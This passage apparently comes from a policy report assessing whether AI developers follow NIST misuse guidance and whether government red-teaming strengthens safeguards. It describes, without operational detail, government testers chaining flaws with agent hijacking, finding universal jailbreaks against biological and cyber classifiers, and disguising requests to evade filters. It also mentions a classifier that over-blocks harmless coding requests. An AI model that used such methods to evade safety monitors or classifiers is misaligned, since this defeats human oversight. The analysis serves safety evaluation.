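The law now also encourages developers to cite standards. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use recognised standards, and the law firm Steptoe advises that companies that don't meet the listed criteria will have to report how they fall short. An article in the National Law Review recommends aligning frameworks with "established standards such as NIST AI 600-1 or ISO/IEC 42001." A company may therefore cite NIST in its framework more because its lawyers advised it to than because its engineers follow NIST's guidance.

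OpenAI has also praised CAISI. In June 2026 it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which proposes making CAISI the federal government's main institution for frontier AI safety. This is good evidence that OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI follows CAISI's guideline.

Signing a testing agreement is better evidence of commitment than citing the guidance, because the company has to let outsiders examine its models. Five companies have signed one with CAISI. But a company can accept government testing and still ignore the rest of the guidance.

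### Disclosures under state law

SB 53 requires large developers to have frameworks, which provide new documents to compare with the guidance. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), each framework must cover risk thresholds, mitigations, reviews before deployment, governance, outside evaluations, cybersecurity and safety incidents. NIST AI 800-1 covers most of the same topics, so a company that obeys the law will appear to follow much of that guideline.

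Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan describes how Anthropic evaluates the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. In its announcement, Anthropic praised California's law for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. OpenAI published a document on 28 May 2026 that it wrote to meet both the California law and the EU code.

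Both companies keep these documents separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and says it includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy alongside its legal framework. California can penalise a company for breaking its published framework, but it is less clear what happens if the company breaks a promise that appears only in its main safety policy.

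Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers have to include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose any involvement of outside evaluators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm. Developers can use a system card, the report many already publish with a model, if it contains this information. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests, so two companies could both comply after doing very different amounts of work.

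### Three independent scorings

Outside researchers have scored developers in several ways, but none of the three main scorings uses NIST AI 800-1 as its standard.

The earliest evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies on eight commitments first made in 2023, including red-teaming, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. The study broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83% and Apple got 13%.

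Some of those points were easy to earn. Every company got one for belonging to a consortium run by CAISI's predecessor, and many got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. But a company that kept its excellent security secret would score zero for security. The evidence ends on 31 December 2024, before NIST's second draft and SB 53, so the scores are a poor guide to what companies do now.

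*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' written policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study was done for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54%.

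The standard was deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it "aspirational". They also scored companies' promises, not their actions. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had scored, so its 34% score is out of date.

The most recent scoring is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave seven experts information on 37 indicators and averaged their grades. The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. The overall grade also covers topics like military contracts and whistleblowing, which have little to do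 with misuse by customers. Since 3 June, the EU has gained the power to enforce its rules on these developers, which may have changed their behaviour.

| Developer | Agreement with CAISI | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Written framework, 2025 | Safety Index, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 2024 | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2026 | 77% (Google) | 20% | C |
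| Microsoft | 2026 | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | None by May 2026 | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | 2026 | Not scored | 16% | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic score highest each time, but the results for Meta and Google DeepMind vary with the documents scored. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's framework makes more explicit promises about analysing threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind does better when the scoring also includes research and model cards.

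### How practice compares with five NIST recommendations

**Threat profiles.** Most of the twelve frameworks name two to four areas of risk, usually including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, but only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or the chains of events that would lead to harm. One of Meta's scenarios is a fully automated attack on a company whose systems have every current security update, and Meta lists capabilities that would make the attack possible. This is close to what NIST recommends. No company publishes estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios are.

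A developer that publishes no threat scenarios may still have threat profiles. NIST advises caution about publishing detailed chemical and biological scenarios, so a developer could follow that advice closely and appear to have done nothing.

**Capability tests.** Developers probably follow the guidance most closely here, but they still have plenty of room for improvement. The Safety Index gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, trials with human participants and outside testing. The Future of Life Institute also praises Anthropic for trying to get the best performance out of its models in some tests, as NIST recommends.

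OpenAI described such testing on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. After internal evaluations and expert assessments of Astra, an unreleased model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. NIST recommends this sort of testing before release but doesn't supply a threshold, and OpenAI compared the results with one from its own policy.

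xAI got a D- for risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute criticises it for publishing no data on its models' ability to do AI research, and for having no procedure that connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release. AI research is largely outside NIST's guideline on misuse, so the missing data is not much of a departure from it. The missing procedure is, because NIST tells developers to decide on release according to the risk they have found.

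**Red-teaming of safeguards.** Wang and colleagues judged that only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their red-teaming covered all the risks in the White House commitments. But those commitments concern red-teaming of models and systems in general, and a red team can look for dangerous abilities without trying to break a filter. The U.S. AI Safety Institute treats attacks on safeguards as a separate practice that needs separate records. If a system card states only that experts red-teamed the model, readers can't tell whether Tarn's filter, for example, resisted two people for an afternoon or fifty for a month.

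The companies scored lowest on the White House commitment to protect model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Wang and colleagues report the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, which limits the average to about 21%.

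The scores are low partly because companies keep details of their defences secret, since a full account would help a thief. The scores also cover companies that mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. Even so, at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping attackers.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would probably have done so without the guidance, since capabilities attract customers. Reporting weaknesses is a better test of whether a developer follows the guidance. In the Safety Index, Anthropic gets a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each get a B-, Meta gets a D+ and xAI gets a D. The grades also reflect the companies' positions on AI regulation, so they are only a rough measure of the disclosure NIST wants.

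### Did the guidance cause the practice?

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September. OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December, with processes for tracking, evaluating and protecting against catastrophic risks. The first draft of NIST's guidance came out in July 2024, so the guidance can't have caused either policy.

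Developers could also have influenced the guidance. NIST received comments from developers and their trade associations, and its second draft suggests that companies align their transparency reports with promises they had already made to the White House and at the 2024 Seoul summit on AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, similarly concludes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the state bills that became law were modest and "mirror industrial practice". A practice could therefore start at one company, enter a guideline or a law, and then reach other companies as an official expectation.

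NIST might still have influenced later versions of company policies. OpenAI issued the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) three months after NIST's second draft. To tell whether the draft influenced the framework, a researcher would have to find changes that match NIST's advice and rule out other causes, such as the EU code, which experts were drafting at the time.

Companies that sign voluntary agreements may also have been more careful to begin with. The first seven companies to make the White House commitments scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean that some companies were promising to do what they already did.

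Changes in Safety Index scores offer a rough check on whether companies that undergo government testing improve faster. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) scored seven of the same companies on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. Over the following year, OpenAI gained 0.18 points and Anthropic gained 0.02. Meta, which had no agreement with CAISI, gained 0.26, as did the Chinese company Z.ai. Google DeepMind gained 0.25 and xAI lost 0.58, but their agreements were only a month old when evidence collection for the later scores ended.

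These figures show no sign that companies with agreements improved faster. They are weak evidence either way, because they cover only seven companies, the indicators changed between editions, and CAISI's help may have improved safeguards in ways the experts couldn't see.

Some companies have also become less cautious since NIST issued its drafts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds. The Safety Index adds that some of them made pausing depend on what competitors do. NIST's guideline evidently didn't prevent this, though NIST had itself softened its advice on cancelling releases.

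### Developers outside the agreements

By the time of the SaferAI scoring, six companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise and had no framework either. The 2026 Safety Index still found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish one.

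Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed the EU code, which requires companies to give one to the EU AI Office. The Chinese companies have less reason to follow an American guideline and may look to their own government's guidance instead. The Future of Life Institute attributes these companies' safety ratings largely to Chinese regulation. It credits Z.ai with some ability to respond to incidents and Alibaba with safety teams at two levels of the company.

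All four companies get an F for risk assessment in the index. This is worrying because they publish the weights of many of their models, so they have more need than OpenAI or Anthropic to test a model before release. They may do more in private than the grade reflects, but of the four, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey, where companies could describe unpublished work.

A company's framework may not cover every risk in the guidance. Cohere, a Canadian developer, excluded radiological and nuclear risks from its framework on the grounds that the methods for studying them are immature. That may be reasonable if its models are too weak to help with such weapons. But immature methods also leave the risks uncertain, and NIST recommends a larger margin of safety when risks are less certain.

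### What would count as good evidence

A researcher could use the documentation lists in NIST AI 800-1 as a checklist, checking whether a system card describes each red team's goal, expertise, time and results, and then doing the same for the other practices. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley have tried something similar with their own guidance. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* adapts NIST's general framework for developers of large models, and a companion document applies their advice to released models.

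A checklist shows only what a company chooses to disclose. Someone would have to inspect Tarn's systems and talk to its staff to find out whether it really requires two people to approve access to its weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) argue that independent auditors should do this, using confidential information and comparing companies' practices with relevant standards. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain business from the proposal, but financial auditors already see confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders can use.

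Most outside assessments of AI companies still rely on public information, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers that share more usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. At the second level, auditors would see more confidential information and examine the whole company. The top two levels, where auditors would have to trust the company much less, aren't yet feasible.

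Even a perfect audit wouldn't show that a company adopted a practice because of NIST. The best evidence of that would be dated internal records. For example, if Tarn introduced its two-person rule in March 2025, and a memo from that month recommended the change because of NIST's draft, there would be a strong case that NIST influenced Tarn. Without such records, researchers could look for an unusual recommendation that no company followed before NIST made it and several followed soon afterwards.

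No public body appears to collect evidence on whether developers follow NIST AI 800-1. The EU AI Office receives confidential reports on models, but it compares them with European rules. SB 53 may help a little because it requires companies to publish and explain any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the changes were sensible.

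H.R. 9363, the House bill on CAISI, would require the centre to assess adoption. CAISI could begin without the bill by asking the five companies with testing agreements which of the twenty practices they use, when they started and why. There is no public sign that it has done so.

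## Does government help make safeguards stronger?

Government testing has made some safeguards harder to defeat. The best evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have described flaws that government testers found and the changes the companies made in response. UK AISI has measured large differences in how long experts need to get past leading models' safeguards. None of this shows how much of the improvement came from government help, or whether fewer people misused the models afterwards. The evidence that published guidelines strengthen safeguards is weaker.

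### What the testers found in 2025

On 12 September 2025, both companies published accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects. In one, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to learn how the system worked, and CAISI later attacked the released product.

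CAISI found two new flaws in OpenAI's agent. Under some conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI thought at first that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

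This is a clear benefit, because the product was already in use and the flaws were serious. But the danger was that an outsider would take over an honest customer's agent, not that a customer would ask for help with a weapon. The repair is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT became better at refusing or filtering harmful requests. OpenAI also doesn't mention a retest.

The other project dealt with biological misuse. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. During the tests, OpenAI switched off some protections, including account bans, so that the testers could examine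 the others separately.

UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the vulnerabilities were mistakes in how OpenAI had set up the product, which let harmful material in or out without triggering the monitors. OpenAI corrected the settings, fixed problems with enforcement and retrained parts of its classifiers. It also measured and improved its monitoring using universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI retested the system after OpenAI changed it.

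According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. This is better evidence than a list of repairs, because the same testers attacked the system before and after the changes. It would be more useful if OpenAI had said how many hours the attacks took at each stage.

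Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions, on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them models with every level of protection from none to full, as well as design documents and a list of known weaknesses. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew how close an attempt had come to succeeding.

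Most of the flaws involved disguising a harmful request or answer so that the classifiers didn't recognise it. Anthropic patched some flaws and improved its detection of others. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others like it. This finding probably mattered, since a company is unlikely to restructure its safeguards over a trivial bug. However, Anthropic doesn't say which institute found which flaw, or how much harder the classifiers became to defeat.

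Both governments treated these accounts as evidence of success. NIST said that CAISI's work had led to "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025) did the same but added no results. The four statements therefore provide two pieces of evidence, both from companies describing their own products.

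### How long experts need to defeat the safeguards

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long it took an expert to find a universal jailbreak in each of two leading systems released six months apart. The jailbreak had to get answers to requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes, because the expert could use a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new attack.

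The UK government claimed "huge strides" in safeguards when it announced the report in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But UK AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that they came from the same developer. If a careless company made the earlier one and a careful company made the later one, much of the gap might reflect the difference between the companies rather than progress over time. UK AISI did find large differences between companies. Some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while specialists needed many hours to break others.

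The comparison also uses only one test of each system. If a search for a jailbreak were equally likely to succeed at any moment, and the average search time were the same for both systems, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first in about one comparison out of 41. Luck would therefore be an unlikely explanation if the pair had been chosen in advance. But UK AISI had studied more than 30 systems and presented these two as an example, so luck is a more plausible explanation than those odds suggest.

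UK AISI scored the attacks by whether the model complied, not by whether its answers were accurate or a beginner could have used them. Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended categories, and UK AISI often needed much less time to get answers to other kinds of harmful request.

The newer results are for cyber misuse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified, including tasks the model carried out in many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says that UK AISI often developed jailbreaks for the next model "within hours".

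| System tested | Type of misuse | Time experts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed earlier system, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Cyber | Often a matter of hours |

The cyber and biological figures can't form a single trend, because developers defend the two areas differently. The GPT-5.6 testers also had advantages that real attackers lack. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and could immediately see how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

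Xander Davies, who leads a red team at UK AISI (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, New York Times, republished by The Star, 2026), says in *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks become more sophisticated as defences get better. An hour of expert effort in 2026 may therefore accomplish more than an hour did in 2024, so a safeguard that still takes experts six hours to break may have improved.

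Even so, seven hours is less than one working day. In Tarn's hospital example, safeguards that took up 10 days of each amateur's time deterred few of them. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop a similar jailbreak. The extra time helps unless an expert publishes a jailbreak that novices can copy.

### Flaws credited to government testers in 2026

Transformer claims that the companies' 2026 system cards credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is true of the safeguards section of the GPT-5.6 card, which doesn't mention CAISI. OpenAI reports there that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, apparently with no loss of skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks it had received, but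 UK AISI expects further testing to uncover similar ones.

The claim about the other card, which covers Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, relies on Transformer's account. That card does include results from external red-teaming of Anthropic's cyber safeguards.

CAISI may still have contributed despite the lack of public credit. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* includes cyber capability tests by both institutes, and these tests help a developer decide how strong its safeguards need to be. CAISI may also have spent its time on questions other than jailbreaks.

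The GPT-5.6 card also gives an example of a published retest, though for a jailbreak that OpenAI found itself with automated tools. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI made changes, which shows that the changes stopped that particular jailbreak.

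OpenAI gives no such figures for the jailbreaks that UK AISI found. After UK AISI reported its GPT-5.5 jailbreak, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. OpenAI may have solved the problem, or another six hours of work might have defeated the new safeguards.

### A stronger filter at a cost to honest users

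Anthropic strengthened a filter with government help in June 2026, under much more pressure. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards because Anthropic offers it to the public. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that it should have declined to look for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government imposed its export controls on both models after learning of the researchers' report.

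Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

The filter clearly became stronger against that technique, but the public may not have become much safer. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration exploit. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so outsiders can't weigh this drawback against the benefit.

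Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the bypass as minor, since it wanted its models back on the market. But its complaint that governments and companies have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is seems fair. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
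- how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it.

UK AISI's hours measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, which is part of the fourth criterion. A jailbreak that took seven hours to find could still be worse than one that took 10 minutes if it unlocked far more dangerous help.

### How much credit belongs to government

Companies were strengthening their safeguards anyway. During 2025, OpenAI ran three other campaigns to test its biological safeguards, totalling more than 5,000 hours. For GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips to search for universal jailbreaks. It also gave four private red-teaming organisations much the same view of its monitors that UK AISI had. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Some of these people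 might have found the same flaws a few weeks later.

UK AISI itself attributes most of the progress to developers' effort, including new training methods, extra monitoring and faster repair of jailbreaks. It also found that differences in models' general abilities accounted for less than 10% of the differences in their resistance to attack. Safeguards therefore don't seem to improve automatically as models get smarter, so someone has to work on them. Government testers do some of this work, and they may persuade a company to do more.

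It is hard to judge government's contribution from published accounts because the companies choose what to publish. A company would rather describe a flaw it fixed in a day than one it couldn't fix. OpenAI deserves some credit for the unflattering report that UK AISI kept finding jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but readers can't tell how many other findings OpenAI left out.

The testers aren't fully independent judges either. UK AISI assesses safeguards that it helped strengthen. If a company has already fixed the weaknesses UK AISI knows how to exploit, the institute's next attack may take longer than one by a criminal with different ideas. UK AISI also depends on the companies for access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, so the institute missed the chance to influence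 the safeguards before launch.

Government testers probably made some safeguards stronger than they would otherwise have been. The most convincing example is UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, because UK AISI found flaws that OpenAI hadn't fixed, OpenAI repaired them, and UK AISI then found the system harder to attack. The size of the benefit is unknown. Most of the evidence is about two companies that were already among the most careful, and testers might accomplish more at a less careful company.

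### Published guidance

There is less evidence that published guidelines strengthen safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic describe changes that followed particular findings about their own systems, and neither credits a guideline with any of those changes. A safeguard that matches the advice in NIST AI 800-1 may have improved for other reasons. OpenAI suggests that hands-on testing also helps governments write better advice.

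By early 2025, developers could read NIST's second draft and UK AISI's first guide to testing safeguards. At the end of that year, UK AISI still found that basic jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Publishing advice was evidently not enough to bring every developer up to a reasonable standard. The advice could still have been useful, because the weakest safeguards might have been worse without it, and UK AISI doesn't say whether the developers of those systems had read it.

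There are good reasons to expect some benefit from government guidance, though they are not measurements of its effect. A guideline can reach thousands of companies, while testers can work with only a few. Some recommendations also resemble measures that companies say are useful. For example, NIST recommends paying outsiders who report flaws, and Anthropic says that such payments bring in many varied reports, although specialist teams are better at finding complex flaws. A small developer that learned of this practice from NIST might well end up with a better filter.

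In October 2026 UK AISI set out the technical practices it considers most urgent for frontier developers, and said it would work with industry to develop them. If it measured developers' safeguards before issuing the advice and again a year later, it would have better evidence of the advice's effect than exists for the earlier documents.

### A study that could settle the question

Comparing models that had government testing with those that didn't would be a poor way to tell whether the testing strengthens safeguards. For example, Mythos 5.1 did not have British testing, and Anthropic reports that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The missing tests may not be the cause, because Anthropic also changed the model itself, and UK AISI's red team looks for sophisticated jailbreaks more than for ordinary failures to refuse.

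A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Suppose 30 developers without testing agreements volunteered. Researchers would randomly assign 10 to receive a published guideline and training on how to use it, and another 10 to work with government testers for two months. The last 10 would carry on as usual and receive both kinds of help after the trial. At the end, a separate red team would attack every system with the same time limit, without knowing which developers had received help.

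The red team would record how long it took to find a universal jailbreak, how much dangerous help the jailbreak unlocked, and how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked. The last measure matters because a developer could otherwise score well by refusing nearly everything. The researchers would publish their method beforehand and the average results afterwards, without describing any attack.

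Thirty developers may be too few, because the time needed to defeat their safeguards might typically differ from the average by a factor of five. With 10 developers in each group, the trial could then reliably detect an eightfold difference, but not a doubling. Testing every system at the start as well would make the results more precise, but researchers would have to report any serious flaws they found, which would help developers who were supposed to carry on as usual.

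There are too few large developers for such a trial, and they wouldn't want to delay their releases. Researchers could instead run an experiment within one company. If OpenAI had safeguards for 20 categories of harmful request, government testers could start with 10 chosen at random, and a separate red team could compare the safeguards in the two groups before the testers moved on to the other 10. Some fixes would strengthen the safeguards in all 20 categories, as Anthropic's restructuring might have done, so the comparison would tend to understate the benefit of government testing.

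Neither trial would show whether misuse fell. Researchers would need records from several companies, because people who fail with one model can try another. Suppose 100 people a year get help with cyberattacks from one company's model, and a better filter stops 80 of them. If 60 of those 80 get the same help from a competitor's model, the first company will record an 80% fall in misuse, but the number of people who get help will fall by only 20%. For cyberattacks, researchers could compare the companies' records with police reports and insurance claims. Chemical and biological attacks are too rare for that, so the time and skill needed to defeat the safeguards may remain the best measure.

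## What has similar voluntary guidance achieved in other fields?

Voluntary guidance in cybersecurity and DNA synthesis persuaded many organisations to adopt better practices, but it left large gaps, and the US government often didn't know how large. By late 2021, federal agencies knew how far organisations had adopted the NIST Cybersecurity Framework in only three of 16 sectors. Companies that sell synthetic DNA have had official advice on screening orders since 2010, yet 36 of 38 companies tested shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to the testers. In both fields the government later made some of the practices compulsory.

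### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014 for organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and water systems. The draft Cyber AI Profile adapts the framework's list of security outcomes. By October 2021 people had downloaded the framework about 1.6 million times. That shows a lot of interest, but the count doesn't distinguish infrastructure operators from other readers, such as students.

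Better evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO recommended that the nine agencies responsible for the 16 sectors find out how much the framework was being used. Four years later, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that they had determined adoption in three sectors, taken first steps in four and done nothing to measure it in the other nine.

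In two of those three sectors, use of the framework wasn't really voluntary. The Defense Department found that about 95% of its relevant contracts contained a clause requiring NIST security rules, which the department had matched to the framework. This doesn't show that contractors followed the rules, and the department's inspector general had found that officials didn't always check. The other sector was the government itself, where an executive order directed federal agencies to use the framework. Even so, a 2018 review rated 71 of 96 agencies as at risk or at high risk, partly because they hadn't adopted parts of it.

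Water was the only one of the three fields where organisations were free to choose whether to adopt the guidance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered utilities free-standing technical assessments, and by October 2021 it counted 146 of 264 eligible utilities as having adopted the framework. These utilities reported carrying out 38% of the recommended activities at their first assessment and 50% after two follow-ups.

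This is the most encouraging result in GAO's report, and it came from combining direct help with a published guideline. But the utilities had asked for the help, so they were probably more motivated than most and might have improved without it. They also still reported doing only half of what the framework recommends, so "adoption" can mean following only part of a framework.

Elsewhere the agencies had only limited evidence. In a survey of small and medium-sized technology businesses, 63 of the 100 that replied used the framework, but some of their sectors contain thousands of businesses. The Agriculture Department sent questions to about 350 food-sector representatives and got too few answers to be useful. Officials had not finished analysing the 857 responses to a transport survey.

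Officials gave GAO several reasons for the missing data. Organisations don't have to adopt the framework or report whether they have. The Treasury said it had no authority to make banks answer questions about it. Some organisations lacked the money or skills to use the framework, and others had more urgent work, such as responding to COVID-19. Officials also had trouble deciding how to measure improvements precisely.

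Agencies knew even less about the framework's results. They had identified improvements in two sectors, water and government facilities, and had begun looking in three more. In an earlier GAO review, described by HSToday, all 12 organisations interviewed used the framework and reported benefits, such as a better understanding of their risks. These interviews can show that the framework is useful to some organisations, but not how much it helps a whole sector.

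These figures don't measure whether attackers succeeded less often. To find that out, researchers would need to compare break-ins at organisations that used the framework with break-ins at similar ones that didn't. They would also need to know about attacks that victims did not disclose.

The government imposed requirements without waiting for such a comparison. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered operators of critical pipelines to report incidents, prepare contingency plans and test their defences. Treasury officials told GAO that financial firms, too, were unlikely to adopt the framework unless their regulators required it.

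### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, explains that this is a good place for a check because an order reveals both what someone wants and who they are. Companies that screen orders compare the requested sequence with known pathogens and toxins, and investigate the customer if something looks worrying. In its advice on biological safeguards in AI models, NIST treats these companies as another line of defence.

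The US government first issued guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, as a voluntary "best practice". Industry turned the guidance into standards and updated them in 2017, and the government finished revising its guidance in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, based its common screening protocol on the government's guidance. That is better evidence of influence on companies than anyone has produced for NIST AI 800-1.

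There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how many companies screen today. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that many major ones do so voluntarily but some providers don't. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a target for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests they think the present share is lower. They also want 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, which is probably harder.

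In a test led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a team under the biologist Kevin Esvelt got the FBI's approval to order from 38 companies fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Esvelt (2024) told the Senate that 36 of the companies shipped the fragments. *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2024) reports that only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

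Members of the industry consortium did little better than other companies. Twelve of the 13 members in the test shipped the orders, compared with 24 of the 25 non-members, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Screening may still be useful, since one team of specialists placed the orders and companies might have caught a less capable customer. But a company could follow the industry's protocol and still ship an order it should have stopped.

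Esvelt did not blame the companies alone. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), though the letter was not a direct response to his results. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls the voluntary system "largely an honor system" and complains that a provider that skips screening may win the order.

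A legal requirement would help with that problem, but it might not have changed what the 12 consortium members did, because they had already agreed to screen. Gammack accepts that the technology also has to improve, partly because AI can help design dangerous sequences that don't resemble anything in the databases.

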